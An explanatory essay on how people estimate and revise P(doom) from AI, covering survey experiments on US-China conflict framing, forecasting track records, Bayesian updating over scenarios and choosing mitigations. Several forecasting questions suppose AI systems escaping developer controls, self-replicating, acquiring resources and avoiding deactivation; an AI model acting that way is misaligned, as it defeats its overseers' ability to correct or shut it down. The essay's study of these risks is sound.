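No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a conflict or a cooperation scenario and then compared their P(doom). The closest large study measured policy preferences. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes a survey in which some people read a short news article about an AI arms race with China. One version urged the US to stay ahead. Another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

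Only the Musk version had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by a reported 27%. The Hawking version described the same danger but had little effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or on a few words of the text. An experiment with a single conflict story could likewise mistake the effect of the story's source or wording for the effect of the conflict it describes.

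In a much smaller pilot, reported in *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the probabilities of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China over the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the US president in a scenario where China was about to hand control of its systems, including its military, to a rapidly improving AI, and advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. Of this group, 38% authorised the strike.

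| US and China will | No scenario | After the crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Allow inspections of each other's AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Mutually and robustly pause AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Move most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

Surprisingly, a story about a looming war made cooperation seem more likely. Readers may have reasoned that such a scare would push the two governments to an agreement, much as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline. If so, a conflict scenario could lower someone's P(doom). In the illustrative scenario set, moving six points of probability from the open race to verified limits lowers the total by about one point (0.06 × 16). The same story could also make a conflict seem more likely or more dangerous, but the pilot didn't measure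 either.

The result is fragile. The combined test of all four questions gave a p-value of 0.04, which is too low if the test treated each person's four answers as independent. The control group had no task, so any exercise about AI and China might have had the same effect. A similar crisis scenario didn't significantly change attitudes to cooperation among about 40 Americans, most of whom already supported cooperation.

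### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test needs at least four randomly assigned groups. One group reads about conflict, one reads about cooperation, one reads both in random order, and one reads an equally long text about AI that is unrelated to risk. The third group could be modeled on a survey outside AI that Jiang (2025) planned and registered in *War and Peace*. The plan was to show Americans an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for the world economy, in random order, and ask how likely a conflict between the US and China is. Each type of scenario should also come in several equally detailed and plausible versions, so that the result doesn't depend on one story or one famous name.

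After reading, everyone would give their P(doom), the probability of each scenario in a set, and the risk of doom if that scenario happened. Asking only for P(doom) could hide large effects. If a conflict story made both war and treaties seem more likely, for example, the two changes might cancel out. Half of each group should also give estimates before reading. Comparing the two halves would show whether giving a first answer makes people stick to it. A second survey a month later would show whether any change lasts.

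Such an experiment would have to be big. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. Answers about P(doom) vary a great deal, so suppose that σ is 25 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,100 people per group, and detecting one as small as the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts poll would take about 5,800. With 21 people per group, as in the Telegram pilot, only a difference of about 22 points would be likely to show up. Using people's first answers as a baseline would reduce these numbers, but only for those who gave one.

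To test whether the scenarios make people more accurate, the experiment would also need questions that resolve soon, such as whether the US and China will sign an agreement on testing frontier models within a year. If readers of the conflict scenario raised their P(doom) by five points but forecast such events no better than the control group, there would be no evidence that the story had improved their estimates. A fifth group could carry out the whole procedure, from weighting the scenarios to calculating the total, because reading a story about a war is very different from assigning the war a probability.

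## What track records say about trusting these estimates

Enough forecasts about AI now have known outcomes to show who has been accurate so far. They come mainly from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from LEAP, and from a leaderboard that tests language models as forecasters. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was.

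### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The tournament's superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and its experts 8.6%, so their scores are

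(1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Both groups did badly here, but a forecaster's overall score is an average over many questions.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

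This stops working for extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the first term. If anyone is left to score the forecast, the score is p², so the best answer is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. Other scoring rules have the same problem, because they all score the lowest forecast best when the event doesn't happen. Permanent disempowerment is different in principle, since people might still be around to score the forecasts.

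Scenario weights are easier to score than P(doom). At the end of 2035, anyone can add up the squared errors for all five weights in the illustrative scenario set. If the open race has happened, the total is

0.5² + 0.1² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.335.

If great-power conflict has happened, the forecaster's Brier score is 1.135. Someone who gave every scenario 20% would score 0.80 whichever one happened. The forecaster would learn something about their political judgment from this comparison, but nothing about whether 20% was the right estimate of existential risk in an open race.

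### Paying people to predict each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for questions that take decades to resolve or never will. The organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and score each team on how closely it predicts the other's median answer, so the results arrive within days.

The idea is that if the other team is skilled and working hard, your best guess at its answer will be the same as your best guess at the truth. This works only if the organisers prevent collusion and discourage everyone from settling on a lazy guess. Karger and colleagues concede that the method can aim at "only intersubjective truth". They would trust it only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real outcomes.

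Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers also rewards the errors they share. Imagine someone in 2022 who saw that language models were about to become good at mathematics, and gave the Olympiad result a 40% chance. This person's Brier score would be 0.36, far better than the superforecasters' 0.955, since lower scores are better. But if the task had been to predict the superforecasters' answer, which was 2.3%, the same 40% would have scored poorly.

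The tournament's prizes partly rewarded accurate predictions of others' forecasts. The participants most worried about AI tended to overestimate others' long-range forecasts, so they would have been at a disadvantage for prizes even if they were right about AI.

### The tournament's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers analysed them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

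| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably produced all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

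The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, while the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In these examples, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

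Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm is still unsuitable for estimating P(doom), because it would give zero however great the danger was.

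The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. These medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating trends.

Averaging forecasts can cancel the errors that people make in different directions, but not the ones they share. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.447. Their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The improvement of 0.087 equals the variance of the three forecasts. If all three had said 10%, the variance would be zero and averaging would not have improved the score.

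### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The organisers also divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The resolved questions don't support giving superforecasters extra weight, which weakens a popular argument for low estimates. Superforecasters had the better records before the tournament, so it seemed reasonable to trust their 0.38% for AI-caused extinction over the AI experts' 3%, as Scott Alexander partly did. Weighting the two figures nine to one in the superforecasters' favour gives 0.64%, while weighting them equally gives 1.69%.

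The opposite argument, that the experts are right about extinction because they predicted AI progress better, isn't much stronger, since someone can accurately predict how fast AI improves and still misjudge the risk of extinction.

The result also does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to extinction risk. The participants were all fairly good forecasters. A comparison group of educated members of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among them. A correlation is hard to detect among people of similar ability. Most of the questions also had little to do with AI, and averaging in scores on topics such as hydrogen prices could hide a link between accuracy on AI and beliefs about AI risk.

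A correlation also compares participants only with one another. If everyone's estimate of extinction were ten times too low or too high, the correlation would be the same. So it can't show that the true risk is between 0.38% and 3%.

### Newer forecasts from LEAP

LEAP has already produced two useful tests of its panel. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. Bazir gives the experts' figure for 2030 as 20%.

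Within a year, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

The Brier score is 0.64 for the 20% forecast and 0.16 for the 60% one. One such result doesn't prove that the experts are badly calibrated, since events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five. Also, the first questions to resolve will mostly be ones where AI moved quickly, because a question with a 2040 deadline can resolve as "yes" in 2026 but not as "no" until the deadline has passed. The tournament's benchmark questions, which asked about scores at fixed dates, are better evidence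 that forecasters have been too cautious.

LEAP's other test also has a fixed date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long a human expert would take on each of more than a hundred tasks. For each AI system, it then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success on a task to the expert's time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

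When LEAP began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

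AI has since advanced further. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than the early version, and METR couldn't use those tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

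People who follow these measurements closely have made the same mistake. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecasts for software engineering look "much too conservative". The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

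ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time of AI time horizons barely changes under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

AI systems also perform much better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, that puts the leading 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam argues that this is 133 times the comparable figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. Someone who uses METR's trend to judge how dangerous an open race would be has to decide whether that danger depends on performance on benchmark tasks or in ordinary work.

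### Forecasts over decades

The forecasts so far cover four years at most, while a P(doom) for 2100 covers 74. The few records on that scale suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the subject. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and it was about 6.1 billion. Around the same time, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

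These are single examples, and people remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. Philip Tetlock and colleagues provide a better record in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), where they scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

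This gives some hope for the weights in a scenario set, because treaties and wars at least resemble things that forecasters have predicted before. It gives less hope for the conditional risks, because nobody has seen machines more capable than humans arrive. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, and by 1988 experts had four decades of experience watching them spread.

Sceptics conclude that long-range forecasts soon become no more accurate than chance, so forecasting existential risk is a waste of effort. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasts a few years ahead can still be useful if they arrive in time to change policy. They expect the most valuable forecasters to be people who keep updating short-range estimates, rather than visionaries who look far ahead.

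The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Once these questions resolve, the organisers can check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

### Asking language models

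A person can also get an estimate from an AI model in seconds, and some AI systems now have good forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark. The company Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters' answers dated from July 2024.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, studied the half of the benchmark drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions include the current market price or crowd forecast, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the figure they were shown, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median.

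ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Much of these models' apparent judgment therefore came from the price included in the question. More elaborate systems can search for information themselves, so the result doesn't show how well they would do without a price.

Extinction risk has no reliable market price, but a model can draw on published surveys instead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at every level of reasoning it offered. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who had answered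 the same question fell between 0% and 70%.

More reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates, but the highest reasoning setting raised the upper end of their stated 90% intervals by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium reasoning. The typical estimate rose with the model's price, from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together but not higher.

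Kauk concludes that the 241 answers behind the 10% figure are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models learned from much of the same text, including published estimates of this very risk, and their developers trained them to answer in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

The cost of this dependence can be large. If n models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of

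n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because that would require knowing the right answer, but a narrow spread is what you would expect from models that had all absorbed the same surveys. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar figures when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

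A model's arguments can be more useful than its risk estimate, because a person can check them. Someone who estimates the risk in an open race at 20% could ask the model for the strongest argument that it is 5%, or for a historical comparison they have missed. If the model gives a good argument, it doesn't matter how many other models would have given the same one.

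## Revising the estimate when new evidence arrives

A person who has built a P(doom) from scenarios will keep hearing relevant news, such as a failed summit or an AI system that escapes its developer's controls. They can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to work out how much an event should change the weight of each scenario. For each one, they need to make one new judgment about how likely the event would be if the world were heading for that scenario.

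### An inspection pilot

Suppose the US and China might start an inspection pilot within two years, in which each country lets the other's inspectors into a few AI data centres. The table gives an invented chance of this under each of the five example scenarios. The illustrative starting weights are the same as before.

| Scenario | Starting weight | Chance of a pilot | Weight × chance | Weight if there is a pilot | Weight if there isn't |
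|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open race | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 20.8% | 59.2% |
| B. Great-power conflict | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| C. Partial coordination | 25% | 40% | 10.0% | 41.7% | 19.7% |
| D. Verified limits | 10% | 80% | 8.0% | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| E. Remainder | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Total (before rounding) | 100% | | 24.0% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column adds up to 24%, the overall chance of a pilot. If the pilot happens, each scenario's new weight is its share of that 24%. Verified limits, for example, goes from 10% to 8/24, or 33.3%. With the conditional risks unchanged, P(doom) falls from 16.4% to

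0.208 × 20% + 0.021 × 30% + 0.417 × 10% + 0.333 × 4% + 0.021 × 10% = 10.5%.

If two years pass without a pilot, the person uses the chances of no pilot instead (90% for the open race, 20% for verified limits and so on) and divides by 76%. P(doom) rises to

0.592 × 20% + 0.125 × 30% + 0.197 × 10% + 0.026 × 4% + 0.059 × 10% = 18.3%.

The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, equals the starting figure: 0.24 × 10.5% + 0.76 × 18.3% = 16.4%. This holds for any coherent set of probabilities, so a person can't expect future evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction on average. If they do, they should change it now. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a sceptic who raised their forecast tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%, because they saw about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost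 certainly upwards.

It is easy to forget to update the estimate when an expected event doesn't happen. If the pilot is equally likely to start in either year, a first year without it should raise P(doom) from 16.4% to 17.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the pilot is not evidence about the danger within each scenario. That would be wrong if the two governments had agreed to inspections because an AI system had frightened them. If the same incident led the person to raise every conditional risk by half, P(doom) after the pilot would be about 15.8%, close to its original value. The person should therefore ask why an event happened before deciding which numbers to change. They should also write down the chances in the third column before they know the outcome, since events often look more predictable afterwards.

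### Which questions are worth watching

The value of information of a question is how much a person expects its answer to change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone whose estimate is 25% and who has found a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. These figures are coherent, because 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%. The expected size of the change is

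0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7 = 7.5 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. When an estimate moves from p to q, the size of the change is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

and the value of information is the average of D over the possible answers, weighted by their chances. They then compare it with the largest value possible, which would come from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux in the example scores about 5% of that maximum. At least half of the worried participants in their project had a question that good, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth nearly 10%.

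On this measure, the inspection pilot scores only about 1%, although it could cut P(doom) by more than a third. Even learning for certain which of the five scenarios will happen would score less than 5%, because catastrophe is possible but unlikely in all of them. Learning whether AI is hard to control would score about 7% if, as in the earlier example, the answer changed the open-race risk to either 38% or 2%. P(doom) would then become 25.4% or 7.4%. Someone with these figures therefore has reason to follow safety research at least as closely as diplomacy.

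### What sceptics and worried experts would watch

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. They illustrate it with one sceptic and one worried expert, the median pair on this measure:

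| | Sceptic's estimate | Worried expert's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the pair's risk estimates, or 1.2 points. That figure comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and a plain weighted average of the gaps gives about 1 point. If the abilities appear, the pair will disagree more than before, because the worried expert would raise their estimate much more. The two estimates will move closer only if the abilities don't appear and the worried expert lowers theirs a little.

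Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own estimates, and the sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster would put AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. The worried group's next most informative questions were about war between major powers and about METR's findings, while the sceptics' were about technology capable of killing everyone and about an AI influencing an election on its own.

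The project included several questions about conflict and cooperation. The worried group, whose median estimate started at 25%, gave these median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
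| An enforced international agreement pauses AI development for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average to 25%. The sceptics' median estimate would also rise if there were a war, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but a pause would lower it only to 0.09%. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated these events as signs of what kind of world they were in, so the 9% doesn't measure how much safety a pause would bring.

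Some events that get a lot of attention had no value for the median person in either group. These included the US government requiring tests of AI systems before deployment, and American economic growth averaging at least 4% a year.

People may also be poor at predicting how they will revise their estimates. When the worried participants had ten minutes to consider two escalating disasters in which AI killed many people, their median estimate of the risk if such disasters happened was 37%. When they had an hour, it was 17%, so they went from treating the disasters as a reason for more worry to treating them as a reason for less. They also often expected new policies to change their estimates very little, yet one of the three who lowered their estimates because of policy news went from 60% to 30%.

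### Getting better questions from experts

The most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms may not be very informative about existential risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked interviewees which events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, would change their estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction, and by how much. The resulting "conditional tree" branches at each event, with a new estimate at the end of each branch.

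The researchers turned the 24 interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated some of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best of these interview questions was whether AI systems would, for example, keep at least 5% of a country's adults from voting, or freeze the assets of 1% of its people for over a year. It scored 3.6% of the maximum value, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

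This probably overstates the method's advantage. The researchers chose the shortlist partly because its questions had scored well with the same eight forecasters in the one-minute round, whereas they chose the platform questions for popularity. All eight forecasters were sceptics, with an average extinction estimate of about 0.25%, and they had already taken part in the project with the worried experts. McCaslin and colleagues found the interviewees through recommendations, so the interviewees don't represent AI experts in general. With so few forecasters, one person's strong opinion could push a question up the ranking, as happened with the question about voting and frozen assets.

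On average, the superforecasters' risk estimates stayed the same if a question about an AI arms race resolved as "yes", and those of a separate group of experts rose by about a tenth. Both groups may have already assumed there would be a race, in which case confirming it would add little.

The experts' estimates nearly doubled if AI systems took away people's freedoms in the way the top question describes. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such a "warning shot" could also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on how governments respond. A warning shot may come soon, so it helps to decide in advance what response would be reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI causes a major harm event by 2050, LEAP's experts and superforecasters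 see a one-in-four chance that it will do so by 2031.

One person can use the same method without any interviews. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes someone who starts with an estimate of 10%, considers a single crux and ends up at 13%. The post doesn't give the inputs, but the result would be 13% if, for example, the crux were 30% likely and the risk were 27% if it happened and 7% if it didn't. Molly treats the mismatch as information, because a crux that changes someone's mind is probably important to them. But the new figure isn't necessarily better, since imagining the crux may have made it seem more likely than it is.

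### How people have revised in public

One online writer published a P(doom) of 3.38% and, about a year later, one of 17.42%. The writer assigns probabilities to eleven claims, such as "superalignment is a tractable problem", and combines them into an "inside view". This rose from 37.5% to 42.2%, mainly because of rapid AI progress and evidence that more intelligent systems don't automatically behave better. The writer then averages the inside view with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.88%:

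0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.2% = 17.4%.

A year earlier, the writer had given superforecasters a weight of 80% and made further large reductions, partly because AI developers and officials had seemed calm. With the new method, the old inside view would have produced 15.5%. So new evidence explains only about 2 of the 14 points, and the change of method explains the rest, as the writer more or less acknowledges. Anyone who changes their method should recalculate the old estimate this way to show readers how much of the change comes from events. The 0.88% also measures something different, the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050.

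Another writer lowered their estimate from 5% to 1% and described both figures as "vibes". The post, written in about half an hour, lists eleven considerations, of which five point to less risk, three point to more, and three are unclear. A commenter objected that it wasn't clear why these added up to that drop.

The objection is a good one because the fall is larger than it looks. The odds against doom rise from 19:1 to 99:1, a factor of 5.2. That is justified only if the evidence as a whole is about five times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. Evidence that strong would lower a 50% estimate to 16%. The first writer's increase requires evidence that is six times as likely in a world that doesn't survive as in one that does.

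In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why he hasn't changed the 20% P(doom) he held before he considered an AI pause realistic. He now sees a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should fall to 12% (0.60 × 20%). He keeps it at 20% partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, and partly because a pause may only delay the danger.

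The first reason can account for much of the difference. Suppose the worlds that get a pause would have had a 10% risk without one, and the other worlds have a 26.7% risk, which averages 20%. If a pause halves the risk where it happens, the total is

0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 26.7% = 18%.

Alexander says he would round such a figure to 20%, because people get annoyed by very specific probabilities. He admits he may also be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. But someone who rounds 18% back to 20% after every small piece of good news will never change their estimate. It is better to keep the exact figure privately and round only when telling other people.

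LEAP's record is less selective than posts by people who chose to write about their estimates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale goes up to 10, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Overall, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

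The gap between the two groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, so they drew similar conclusions from nine months of events. But the question measures AI's importance, not its danger, so a panellist who moved AI from electricity's level to agriculture's could have become more hopeful, more worried or both.

### Double counting, deference and mood

Counting one piece of evidence twice can distort an estimate as much as ignoring it. Suppose the US and China announce the inspection pilot, and a week later a summit statement welcomes it. If the person updates on the statement as though it were a second, unrelated pilot, P(doom) falls from 10.5% to 7.0%, and the weight on verified limits rises from 33% to 58%. They should instead ask how likely the statement was in each scenario, given that the pilot had already been announced. If it was about equally likely in all five, the statement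 shouldn't change the estimate or the weights.

Double counting is harder to spot in a list of reasons. The writer who moved to 1% counted the spread of AI revenue among many companies as two reasons for less risk. The same writer admitted possibly double counting reasons for more risk, by listing both general geopolitical instability and conflict between the US and China. In the post that ended at 17.42%, rapid AI progress raised the writer's inside-view estimate and also reduced their trust in superforecasters, who had underestimated that progress. Using one fact for two purposes can be legitimate, but each use needs its own justification. Superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of progress are only weak evidence that they are wrong about extinction.

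Other people's opinions often cause double counting too. One sceptic in the project doubled their forecast because most of the others had higher ones, citing "Wisdom of the crowds". Alexander mostly follows his colleagues' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, siding with the one whose worldview he more often agrees with in conversation. Deferring like this is reasonable when the other person knows something you don't. But if five friends raise their estimates after reading the same METR report, they provide little more evidence than the report does, and someone who has read it may learn almost nothing from them. If the friends also follow one another, a small change can grow without new evidence. Asking each friend what changed their mind usually shows whether they have new evidence.

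Mood is harder to rule out, since a person in a gloomy week can find good reasons for a higher number. To measure its effect, they can repeat the whole estimate a few times during a quiet month without looking at their earlier answers. If the results range from 13% to 20% when nothing has happened, then a rise from 16.4% to 18.3% after a missed deadline is well within their normal variation. They should still make the change if it comes from a calculation they wrote down beforehand. If it comes only from feeling more worried, they should leave the estimate alone until they can name the event behind the change and the scenarios that made that event more likely.

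## Choosing mitigations across likely and unlikely scenarios

In the example scenario set, the open race is the most likely scenario and accounts for 61% of the total risk, while great-power conflict would be the most dangerous if it happened. Someone deciding which to work on needs to estimate how much risk each possible measure would remove and compare that with the effort it takes, because neither a scenario's share of the risk nor its danger shows how much good the work would do.

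### Four measures at the same price

Imagine four measures that cost the same. Their effects, like the figures in the scenario set, are made up.

- Race safeguards, such as shared safety tests for competing developers, cut the risk in an open race from 20% to 19%.
- War safeguards, such as keeping AI away from the control of nuclear weapons, cut the risk in a great-power conflict from 30% to 24%.
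- Treaty work moves two percentage points of probability from the open race to verified limits.
- Safety research makes AI slightly easier to control everywhere, which cuts every scenario's risk by a twenty-fifth.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the person halves the probability of great-power conflict, from 10% to 5%, and gives the other five points to the open race.

| Measure | Calculation | Risk removed (percentage points) | If war is half as likely |
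|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 16.4 / 25 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| War safeguards | 0.10 × 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Race safeguards | 0.50 × 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Treaty work | 0.02 × 16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

War safeguards initially rank second, above race safeguards. War is only one-fifth as likely as an open race, but the same money reduces the risk of doom in a war by six times as much as it does in a race. If the estimated probability of war is halved, war safeguards fall to last place, even though overall P(doom) falls only from 16.4% to 15.9%.

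A small change in the other direction matters too. If the person moves probability from the open race to war, war safeguards become a better choice than safety research once war is more than 11% likely, which is about the probability the rule of succession gave for war alone, without sabotage. At that point P(doom) is 16.5%, so the best choice has changed while the total has changed by only a tenth of a percentage point. It therefore helps to look for questions whose answers would change the choice of measure, which may not be the ones with the highest value of information for P(doom).

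The choice of mitigation depends on prices as much as on probabilities. If treaty work cost half as much, the same money would buy twice as much of it. If that doubled the effect, treaty work would remove 0.64 points of risk, almost as much as safety research.

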